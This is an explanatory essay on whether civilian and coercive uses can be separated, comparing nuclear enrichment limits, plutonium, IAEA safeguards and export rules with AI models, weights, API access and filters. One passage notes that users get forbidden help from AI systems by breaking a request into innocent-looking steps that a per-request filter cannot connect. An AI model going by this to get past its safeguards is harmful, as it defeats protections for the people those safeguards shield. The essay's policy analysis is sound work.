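# Separating civilian from coercive uses: nuclear power compared with general-purpose AI

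## Two technologies that serve both civilian and coercive ends

Nuclear technology and general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) both have civilian and coercive uses. A uranium enrichment plant can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. An AI model that drafts letters and corrects accounting software can also sift surveillance records or look for ways into an enemy's computers. Since the 1950s, governments have tried to spread nuclear power without spreading nuclear weapons by limiting how far states enrich uranium, keeping accounts of the material, sending inspectors and restricting exports. Most countries that run power reactors today have no nuclear weapons. Whether governments could do something similar for AI depends on how the two technologies work and what separating their uses would involve.

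Coercive use means using a technology to compel, attack, watch or suppress people, whether by armed forces, police, intelligence services or private actors. The term is broader than "military use", which matters for AI because a police force that runs a model over street-camera footage is a civilian body doing coercive work. Separability is the degree to which a society can allow a technology's civilian uses while preventing its coercive ones. It depends on institutions as well as on the technology.

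### Fission, the two bomb materials and the fuel cycle

Nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, describes the process in *What is Nuclear Energy?* A neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, which splits into two smaller nuclei and releases heat, radiation and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A power station uses the heat to make steam, which drives a generator.

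A reactor runs steadily when each fission causes, on average, one more. In a bomb, each fission causes more than one, so the reaction grows almost instantly into an explosion and stops when the material has blown itself apart. The two most important materials for bombs are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, according to the US National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials*.

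Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form (isotope) that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want 90 per cent or more. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays, so every reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some, whatever its owner intends. The National Academies estimate that a large power reactor produces 220 to 270 kilograms of plutonium a year. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA treats roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which it cannot rule out the making of one bomb.

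The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) describes the stages that take uranium from mine to power station in *The nuclear fuel cycle*. Mills crush the ore and extract a concentrate known as yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated, and an enrichment plant processes the gas. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, stacks the pellets in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies. The Utah Office of Energy Development's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) estimates that one pellet, about the size of a thumbnail, yields roughly as much electricity as a ton of coal. Operators replace about a third of a reactor's fuel every one to two years and cool the spent assemblies under water for several years.

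Spent fuel contains plutonium mixed with unused uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. To extract the plutonium, a state needs a reprocessing plant, which dissolves the fuel and separates the elements chemically. Some countries do this for civilian reasons and put the plutonium back into reactors as mixed-oxide fuel, as the IAEA's *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* explains. The United States currently does not, according to the *Fuel cycle* entry published by its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A civilian fuel cycle therefore comes closest to producing bomb material at the enrichment plant, if its operators enrich uranium past reactor level, and at the reprocessing plant.

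### How developers make and run a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many tasks on instruction without being trained specifically for any one of them. Its developers build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected processing units, and train it on examples instead of writing rules for each task. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. After training, all of the model's abilities are stored in its weights.

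Training has stages too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, describes the scale of each. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images, or with rewards for answers that people prefer. This needs far less computing. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Ability can thus pass from one model to another even when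 the owner of the stronger one never hands over its weights.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it happens every time a user asks a chatbot a question. Both training and inference take compute, which means the chips and the calculations they perform. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

Two further distinctions matter for any attempt at control. The first is between a model and a system. ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI, its developer, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software, which can include filters for harmful requests. Someone who has only the model has none of this added software. The second distinction is between closed and open weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests, or it can publish an open-weight model,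 which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. The physical comparison with uranium is weakest here, because a kilogram of enriched uranium is in one place at a time and a reactor uses it up, while a set of weights can be in a thousand places and does not wear out.

### Four places to draw a line

A rule meant to permit civilian uses and prevent coercive ones can apply to four things: the material or model, the facility or organisation that holds it, the user, and the act.

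The IAEA classes uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as "indirect use" material, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further. Uranium at or above 20 per cent is "direct use" material. AI developers can similarly limit what a model is able to do by removing texts that contain dangerous knowledge from its training data, in the hope that the model never acquires it. Such limits are attractive because they still apply when someone steals reactor fuel or copies a model, since that person must still enrich the fuel or supply the missing knowledge.

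Separation can also rely on a boundary around a building or an organisation. Under the most common type of agreement with the IAEA, a state declares its reactors, enrichment plants and other nuclear facilities, and provides design information before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors then check, among other things, that nobody produces undeclared material there. An AI company does something loosely similar when it uses a new model only inside the firm. Inspecting declared plants gives no direct view of undeclared ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders also know very little about the models that AI companies run internally.

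The rules for nuclear material depend heavily on who the user is. Most states have accepted safeguards (the IAEA's accounting, surveillance and inspection) on all their nuclear material. The five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have only made voluntary offers, so identical centrifuges can fall under different rules depending on the country they are in. AI developers can choose their users by keeping the model weights and selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines. The developer can then refuse a customer or close an account.

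The last kind of control targets the act of misuse. In the nuclear case, this act is diversion, which means moving declared material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown use. The material and the plant may be unchanged, and the violation lies in what somebody does with them. A filter that blocks harmful requests or answers in an AI system works on the same principle, since it leaves the model's abilities intact and tries to stop one use of them. People also evade the two controls in similar ways. The IAEA watches for "protracted diversion", in which a state takes small amounts over a long period until it has enough for a bomb, and users of AI systems sometimes get forbidden help by breaking a request into smaller steps that look innocent. An inspector can use a set of accounts to add up the small amounts, but a filter that judges each request on its own can't connect the steps.

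In practice, a state on its way to a bomb may cross several lines. In the IAEA's example of an "acquisition path", the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility and then produces plutonium metal at an undeclared one. If a control fails at one of these points, a control at another may still stop the state. This is a reason to ask which of the four places any proposal for AI relies on, and what other controls would remain if it failed there.

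### Distinguishability and integration

Most of these lines work only if somebody can notice a breach. Scholars of arms control use the word distinguishability for how easily an observer can tell the civilian from the military use of a technology. It has four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and construction. A microscopic biological agent gives an observer much less to go on.
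- **Development path.** The question is whether the civilian and military versions need separate designs and production lines or come out of the same equipment.
- **Deployment pattern.** By the 1970s the superpowers launched their space rockets from well-known sites above ground and kept many of their missiles in underground silos, so an observer could learn a good deal from where a rocket stood.
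- **Speed of conversion.** If the switch from civilian to military use takes a long time, outsiders have longer to see it happening.

The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components, and 3 to 12 months if it started with uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235. These conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the state has built and tested the rest of the device.

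A technology can score differently on each attribute, so an overall verdict involves some judgement. Distinguishability also differs from separability. An observer may recognise a warship at once but be unable to prevent its construction. Conversely, a supplier that refuses to sell a machine to anyone does not need to tell good buyers from bad, though it also gives up the civilian benefits.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It rises as the technology performs a wider range of tasks and as each additional use becomes cheaper. A technology with low integration is niche. The level can differ between the two realms. Armies use armoured vehicles for many purposes, for example, while civilians use them for little beyond moving cash and other valuables. Integration matters because foreign inspectors who check one application of a widely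 used technology will probably learn about other weapons and trade secrets too, so governments will be slower to let them in.

### The claim that AI is "completely inseparable"

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, December 2025) examines coordination failures, in which competitors who each act sensibly leave everyone worse off, and compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points. On dual use, Dasdan grants nuclear programmes "some separability" because power stations run on low-enriched uranium, bombs require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and outsiders can monitor enrichment. He calls AI research and development "completely inseparable between civilian and military applications". He argues that the same models, training methods and hardware serve both, so restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible".

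This preliminary working paper has a single author, who discloses that he wrote it with AI assistance and asks for criticism. It concerns AI at or near human-level general intelligence, not the products now on sale, and its passage on inseparability offers reasoning but no evidence from cases. The claim is still specific enough to be worth testing, though both halves of it need qualification.

Civilian and coercive uses of nuclear technology are harder to separate than they look. Before any civilian nuclear power station existed, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) told the US government in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that atomic weapons rest on "the same industry and the same technology" with which people everywhere try to raise their standard of living. Dean Acheson's committee, which had commissioned the report, saw "little hope" in an agency with only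 police-like powers over national programmes. It preferred an international authority that would carry out the dangerous activities itself. States never created one, and settled for something closer to the policing that the committee distrusted.

Physics only partly supports Dasdan's distinction. According to the National Academies, commercial enrichment plants could in principle enrich reactor fuel to weapon grade, and uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent has already received half or more of the separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) needed for weapon-grade uranium. A limit on enrichment also doesn't address plutonium, which forms in reactors that burn low-enriched fuel. Plutonium of almost any isotopic composition can be used in a weapon. The difficulty of reprocessing and the rules and inspections that states have accepted keep it from being used that way.

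Civilian and coercive uses of AI can be partly separated. Dasdan's argument against separation is strongest for the base model, where a general skill such as writing code cannot be divided into civilian and military parts. But he also describes civilian and military AI as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and a developer can control deployment by choosing its users and blocking particular acts. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to serve an army or a police force, however useful the model would be to them. These controls sometimes fail, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current technical safeguards as improving but still significantly limited. The company's controls also do not stop an army that trains its own model or downloads an open-weight one.

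## How enrichment limits separate reactor fuel from bomb fuel

Dasdan's "some separability" rests mainly on the gap in enrichment between reactor fuel and bomb material. Inspectors can measure this gap, and nobody can close it chemically because uranium-235 and uranium-238 react almost identically. An enrichment plant has to separate them by a mass difference of little more than one per cent. In the usual method, described in the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Nuclear Fuel: Actions Needed to Enhance Cost Reporting* (2026), operators spin uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones gather near the centre. Each centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through long lines of them.

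### What changes between 0.7 and 90 per cent

A few reactor designs run on natural uranium, which is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. These low concentrations are enough because the reactors slow their neutrons down, and a slow neutron is far more likely than a fast one to split uranium-235. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, and in most power stations they slow down by colliding with the hydrogen in the cooling water.

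A bomb's chain reaction must finish before the heat drives the material apart, so it has to run on fast neutrons. In ordinary reactor fuel, uranium-238 makes up at least 95 per cent of the uranium, and it absorbs or slows too many fast neutrons for such a reaction to keep going. The fuel therefore can't explode as a bomb does, although an accident can melt it, and steam or hydrogen can blow the reactor building apart.

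Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) write in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* that a fast chain reaction becomes possible above about 6 per cent enrichment, though the mass needed for a weapon would be prohibitively large. That mass shrinks as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20 per cent, the legal boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. No power station needs uranium at 60 per cent, the level to which Iran has enriched part of its stockpile. Weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent because it keeps a bomb small.

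Kemp and colleagues trace the history of the 20 per cent legal limit. In 1954 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied several enrichment levels because the United States wanted to export research reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10 per cent could not be used in a weapon in any quantity. It judged that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent had "weapon significance" in large enough quantities, so it allowed exports up to 20 per cent only in smaller amounts. After a further study in the mid-1960s, the Commission exempted all uranium below 20 per cent from its domestic security rules, regardless of quantity. The reasons are still classified, but uranium enriched to 10 to 20 per cent was then rare outside research reactors. It may also have seemed a minor risk compared with plutonium, which the Commission's industry advisers expected to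 fuel future reactors.

### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

The percentages suggest that fuel at 4 per cent has barely started on the road to 90. Measured by effort, it has covered most of it. Engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU), and SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* sets out the calculation. A plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass T of leftover uranium, called tails. Each has its own share x of uranium-235. Both the total uranium and the uranium-235 must balance:

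F = P + T

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + T·x(T)

A value function then gives each batch a number for how thoroughly its isotopes are sorted:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the batch approaches either pure isotope. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(x(P)) + T·V(x(T)) − F·V(x(F))

The two balances show that making 1 kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with tails of 0.3 per cent, takes 218.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is therefore 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

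Producing 1 kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 3 per cent, with tails of 0.2 per cent, takes only about 4.3 SWU, according to a teaching note from MIT. But a kilogram of bomb material takes many kilograms of fuel. The table divides the 193 SWU into steps, assuming that every step after the first returns its tails at the natural level, so that they can be reused as feed.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at that level | Work done so far | Share of the total |
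|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 27 kg | 143 SWU | 74 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 189 SWU | 98 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100 per cent |

The reason is easier to see by counting atoms. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 4 per cent uranium-235 reduces that number to 24, and enrichment to 20 per cent reduces it to four. At 90 per cent, there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Most of the uranium-238 has therefore been removed by the time the uranium can fuel a power station. The share of the work already done in making reactor fuel varies somewhat with assumptions about tails, but the National Academies also put it at half or more.

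Civilian plants enrich uranium on a very large scale. The 96 large American power reactors need about 15 million SWU a year, according to EIA figures cited by the GAO, or about 156,000 per reactor on average. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes 193 SWU per kilogram, so one reactor's share could produce about 800 kilograms of it. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so a year's fuel for one reactor takes as much enrichment work as the uranium for nearly thirty bombs.

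Enrichment level distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material well, but it is a poor way to distinguish the plants that make them. Someone who steals fresh fuel enriched to 4 per cent can't make it explode without enriching it further, and few have the plant to do that. Four companies hold more than 99 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited by the GAO. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) judged that non-state groups could not make bomb material themselves, but that a group which obtained finished highly enriched uranium might find the expertise to build a crude device. The low enrichment of ordinary fuel therefore gives strong protection against thieves, but much less against a government that can enrich the fuel further in its own centrifuges.

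An enrichment plant can switch from one product to another with little change, as American practice shows. In September 2025 the NRC allowed Urenco USA to enrich uranium up to 10 per cent at its New Mexico plant, following changes to plant systems and procedures and a readiness review. Nuclear News' *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent* (2025) reported that all present and future centrifuge lines there will be licensed for both ordinary fuel and the 5 to 10 per cent range. The company finished its first cylinder of the new product in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Urenco USA produces first commercial LEU+ in New Mexico* (2026). It would need a separate facility and another authorisation to go above 10 per cent.

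A government can plan in advance to convert a plant from low to high enrichment. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads and works against proliferation, intends to open a pilot enrichment plant in Tennessee in 2035. The GAO reports that the plant may begin with low-enriched uranium and that the NNSA expects to convert it around 2049 to make highly enriched fuel for submarines and aircraft carriers.

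Low enrichment doesn't guarantee a peaceful purpose. Two reactors owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, run on low-enriched uranium and supply electricity to the public grid. They also produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that the United States uses in its warheads.

A general-purpose AI model resembles the enrichment plant more than the fuel. In building it for civilian customers, its developer has already produced most of what a coercive user would want. A limit on AI that worked as the 20 per cent line does for stolen fuel would have to ensure that a coercive user who obtained a model could do no harm with it unless they also controlled something scarce.

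### The dispute over high-assay fuel

Reactor designers are now moving towards the legal line of 20 per cent. The industry calls fuel between ordinary reactor grade and that line high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), though some writers start the range at 5 per cent and others at 10. Many of the new designs need it, especially very small reactors, which lose so many neutrons that they could not start on ordinary fuel. Most designers favour 19.75 per cent, since more uranium-235 nearly always makes their work easier. TerraPower's Natrium reactor would average 18.5 per cent and Oklo's Aurora would use 19.75. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* attributes both figures to Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

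Lyman, R. Scott Kemp, Mark Deinert, Frank von Hippel and Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, wrote the 2024 article in *Science* that started the dispute. They argue that the amount of fuel in the new power reactors brings back the problem that regulators set aside in the 1960s. A research reactor holds little high-assay fuel, while the cores of the new reactors would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. Using published data and a formula from the wartime bomb project, they estimate that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. They also estimate that several hundred kilograms to a tonne at 19.75 per cent could make a bomb at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so a single reactor might contain enough. They want American weapons laboratories to review the question and independent scientists to check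 the result. On present information, they would either keep power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 per cent or guard larger amounts of more enriched fuel as strictly as bomb material. Current rules for HALEU are meant to detect theft early, whereas the rules for the strictest category require guards to prevent it.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that research reactors had run on high-assay fuel for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, which it credited to IAEA inspection, accounting and physical protection. It said that engineering a weapon from this material would be highly complex, and impossible for certain fuel types. It also objected to the United States unilaterally changing a threshold that countries had agreed through the IAEA, and rejected as inflammatory the claim that countries with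 high-assay fuel would be "only days away from a bomb".

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, were also unconvinced by the case for a lower limit. On policy, they argue that any limit should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and they think a lower one would do real damage to civilian nuclear technology.

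The clean record of research reactors is little evidence about the safety of cores many times larger, and a reply in *Science* in January 2025 made this point. According to Maize, the reply said that the existing standards date from a time when reactors used high-assay fuel only in small quantities. The Society was also wrong to complain that the article calls material weapons-usable merely because it has a finite critical mass (the least amount that can sustain a chain reaction), since the article estimates explosive yields. But "days away" assumes a government that has already prepared everything else a bomb requires, and the 12 per cent figure comes from a rough public formula that outsiders cannot check against classified test results. Both camps agree that the NNSA should study the risk.

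The NNSA seemed willing, and its administrator, Jill Hruby, announced on 2 January 2025 that it was "finalizing plans" for a National Academies report. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel helped to found, traces this step to the *Science* article. Hruby's *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025) lists reactor type, enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel as factors that bear on the risk, which implies that the enrichment percentage alone does not determine it. The administration changed less than three weeks later, and no such report seems to have appeared since. Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) took up the proposal for stricter guarding.

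The US government has moved ahead on fuel policy without waiting for the study. The GAO found that by August 2026 the Department of Energy had awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build high-assay capacity, and more than 15 advanced reactor designs were at some stage of licensing. The department expected to have about 21 tonnes of the fuel available for demonstration reactors by the end of 2028, probably less than developers want. Forecasts of later demand vary widely. The department's 2024 forecast rises from 50 tonnes a year in 2035 to about 500 in 2050.

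Part of the early supply comes from old bomb material. The NNSA's non-proliferation office mixes surplus highly enriched uranium with less enriched uranium until the enrichment falls below 20 per cent, then passes it to industry. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) presents this as help for the American nuclear industry, alongside the office's work on building safeguards into new reactors. The diluted uranium is no longer legally classed as bomb uranium, but its enrichment is in the range that the *Science* paper raises concerns about.

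### Plutonium and the missing threshold

Enrichment limits do not address the plutonium in spent fuel. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so anyone who can reprocess the fuel does not need centrifuges.

The hope for a similar safe grade of plutonium is based on its isotopes. Plutonium-239 forms first. If it stays in the reactor, some of it absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240, and heavier isotopes follow. Power station operators leave fuel in the reactor for years to get the most energy from it, so their plutonium, known as reactor-grade, contains much more plutonium-240 than plutonium made for weapons.

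The mixture of isotopes in reactor-grade plutonium makes it harder to use in a weapon. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, which lowers the yield. Other isotopes produce heat, and one decay product gives off penetrating radiation that endangers workers. *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* describes these difficulties. The text is reproduced by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigns against nuclear power. Whether the difficulties are a barrier to making a weapon has been disputed for decades.

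In 1977 the United States revealed that it had successfully exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in Nevada in 1962. This test is the main evidence that such plutonium can be used in a bomb, but Jones (2013) notes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium* that its details have caused some of the fiercest controversy. The government disclosed little beyond a yield below 20 kilotons. Part of the difficulty is the term "reactor-grade". An American technical document of 1963 classed plutonium as non-weapon-grade if it contained more than 7.7 per cent plutonium-240, and power reactors today produce plutonium with far more than that. A sceptic can therefore accept that the test worked but doubt that its plutonium resembled that in modern spent fuel.

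In a 1997 assessment that Kemp and colleagues quote, the Department of Energy concluded that a state or group with only first-generation designs could build a weapon from reactor-grade plutonium with a reliable yield of one or a few kilotons, and probably more. One or a few kilotons is much less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb but still enough to destroy a city centre. The department's judgement matters more for policy than the exact composition of the plutonium used in the 1962 test, because although a poor isotope mix can make plutonium less attractive for weapons, governments can't treat it as safe the way they treat uranium enriched to 4 per cent.

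The practical barrier is therefore reprocessing, and pressure to commercialize it is growing in the United States. In April 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a think tank, published an assessment urging the government to support commercial recycling of spent fuel. It argued that economics, waste and proliferation risk were smaller obstacles than they had been. One of the assessment's three authors runs fuel cycle technology at Oklo, which plans its own recycling plant, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment*.

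The government is also offering industry plutonium from weapons programmes. In May 2026 it chose Oklo and four other firms to negotiate for almost 20 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium to use as reactor fuel, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Provide Plutonium From Atomic Bombs to Fuel Nuclear Plants* (2026). Senator Edward Markey had asked the president to cancel the scheme, writing that the amount would be enough for about 2,000 bombs and that the government had never before made such material available to private companies. Reactors would use up some of this plutonium and leave the rest poorly suited to weapons. Until then, keeping it out of bombs would depend entirely on guarding and accounting for the material, whereas ordinary fuel is enriched too little to be used in a bomb.

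### The hope of denaturing

In 1946, planners hoped to make both plutonium and uranium-235 hard to use in bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by Barnard and colleagues, proposed an international authority that would leave safer activities to nations and private firms. The authority would own large reactors that made "denatured" plutonium and generated power as a by-product. Uranium-235 could be denatured too. According to the report, the denatured materials would "not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives" but would still serve peaceful purposes. Time magazine called this claim the "heart & soul" of the report, because the plan relied on distributing the harmless material freely.

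Secrecy kept the board from explaining denaturing, and the public expected too much of it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together a group of its leading scientists. Twelve of them, including Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, signed an explanation that the State Department released on 9 April 1946. Denaturing meant adding another isotope of the same element, which could not be removed chemically. Removing it would require a plant like those that had enriched uranium at Oak Ridge during the war, though smaller.

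The scientists estimated that building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If the plant already existed, bomb production might be only months away. They warned against counting on as much as a year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. Denaturing some materials would only make a weapon less effective, they added, and denaturing alone could not remove the danger of atomic war.

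The larger plan first failed for political reasons. The United States took a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946, but it did not win support, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the proposal. By 1950 the plan was also out of date. Sumner Pike, acting chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Acheson that the Soviet Union now had atomic weapons, that stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium had grown very large, and that civilian atomic power was developing more slowly than hoped.

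Denaturing had technical weaknesses that no treaty would have fixed. The obvious denaturant for plutonium is plutonium-240, which power reactors already produce. If governments must treat reactor-grade plutonium as usable in weapons, they must treat denatured plutonium the same way. The unwanted isotopes also make it a worse civilian fuel. *Two Steps Forward for Nuclear Fuel*, a Breakthrough Institute newsletter reposted by Shanahan (2026), explains that after plutonium has gone through an ordinary reactor a second time, so much of it no longer splits readily in such reactors that fuel makers have not recycled it again. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons, can still burn it, and Russia has begun to try this.

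Denaturing works for uranium, within the limits that the twelve scientists set. When the NNSA blends down bomb uranium, it denatures the material in the 1946 sense, and anyone who wants the bomb material back needs an enrichment plant. About a quarter of the separative work would remain if the blending stopped at 4 per cent enrichment, and about 8 per cent if it stopped at just under 20 per cent, the level that most designers of the new reactors want.

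## How safeguards and supply rules keep nuclear programmes civilian

Enrichment limits do little to hold back governments, so the separation depends on a treaty promise by states and on inspectors who check whether they keep it. Suppliers add another obstacle by refusing to sell the most sensitive plants to most buyers.

### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". That last phrase rules out the "peaceful" explosions that some governments then wanted for digging canals and harbours. Under Article III, these members accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every member also agrees not to export nuclear material or specially designed equipment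 to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will cover the material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises technical cooperation. Under Article VI, the nuclear powers also agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Most members read Article IV as allowing both under inspection, while the United States has long denied that it creates a specific right to enrich. In practice, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium as members without nuclear weapons. A state can therefore lawfully build the plants it would need to make bomb material without making any, a position arms control scholars call latency. It can later leave the treaty on three months' notice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares nuclear safeguards with five arrangements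 for overseeing AI and counts this exit among the safeguards' main weaknesses.

The treaty also distinguishes explosive from non-explosive uses, so it permits some military ones. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the usual type, may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor once it has made an arrangement with the IAEA. The older "item-specific" agreements cover only listed plants and materials, but forbid using those for any military purpose. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have agreements of this kind. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that the listed items in all three had stayed in peaceful use. That conclusion does not cover the weapons programmes these countries run elsewhere.

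### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors judge how serious missing nuclear material is by comparing it with what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. How quickly inspectors have to notice missing material depends on the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn that material into bomb components.

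| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal in the 2001 glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxide or other compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

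The detection goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and applied to states where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities. The edition that replaced it (IAEA, 2022) keeps the same quantities and conversion times but handles detection more flexibly. Planners now work out the routes a particular state could take to a bomb, then decide how likely inspectors should be to detect each step and within what period.

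Even under the old goals, inspectors allowed themselves a month, while a state could finish metal parts in 10 days on the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions about its preparations. This gap matters less if few states are ever that well prepared, but outsiders have very little time to react when a programme has large stocks of separated plutonium.

### From declaration to conclusion

A state with a comprehensive agreement first reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making, so they don't cover mines and ore mills. The state divides its facilities into accounting zones and reports each month's changes in the material they hold. Inspectors compare every new plant with the design the state submitted and return to check for alterations.

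At intervals, the operator measures everything in a zone and closes the books:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the opening stock, X the receipts and other increases, Y the shipments and other decreases, and PE the closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 500, ships 480 and then finds 117 in store, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. At a power reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, MUF should be zero. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never reach zero, because some material clings to pipes or goes out with the waste, and no measurement is exact.

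The same sum could not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, since copying them removes nothing from the original.

An operator who wanted to cheat could falsify the books, so inspectors take their own measurements. They rarely measure everything. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of containers to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, D is how many of them a cheat would have to tamper with, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of those. Suppose that a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. Someone who wants 8 kilograms must empty four. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 44, while 16 give them an even chance. A subtler thief could take half a kilogram from each of 16 cans. Inspectors would then need to check only 14 to include one of those, but their instruments would have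 to notice that a quarter of its contents was missing.

Seals and cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. One type of seal runs a fibre-optic loop through a lid or door and records every opening. If the seal is intact and the cameras show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. If the seal is broken, they measure again, although the break doesn't prove theft, since a worker may have cut the seal by accident.

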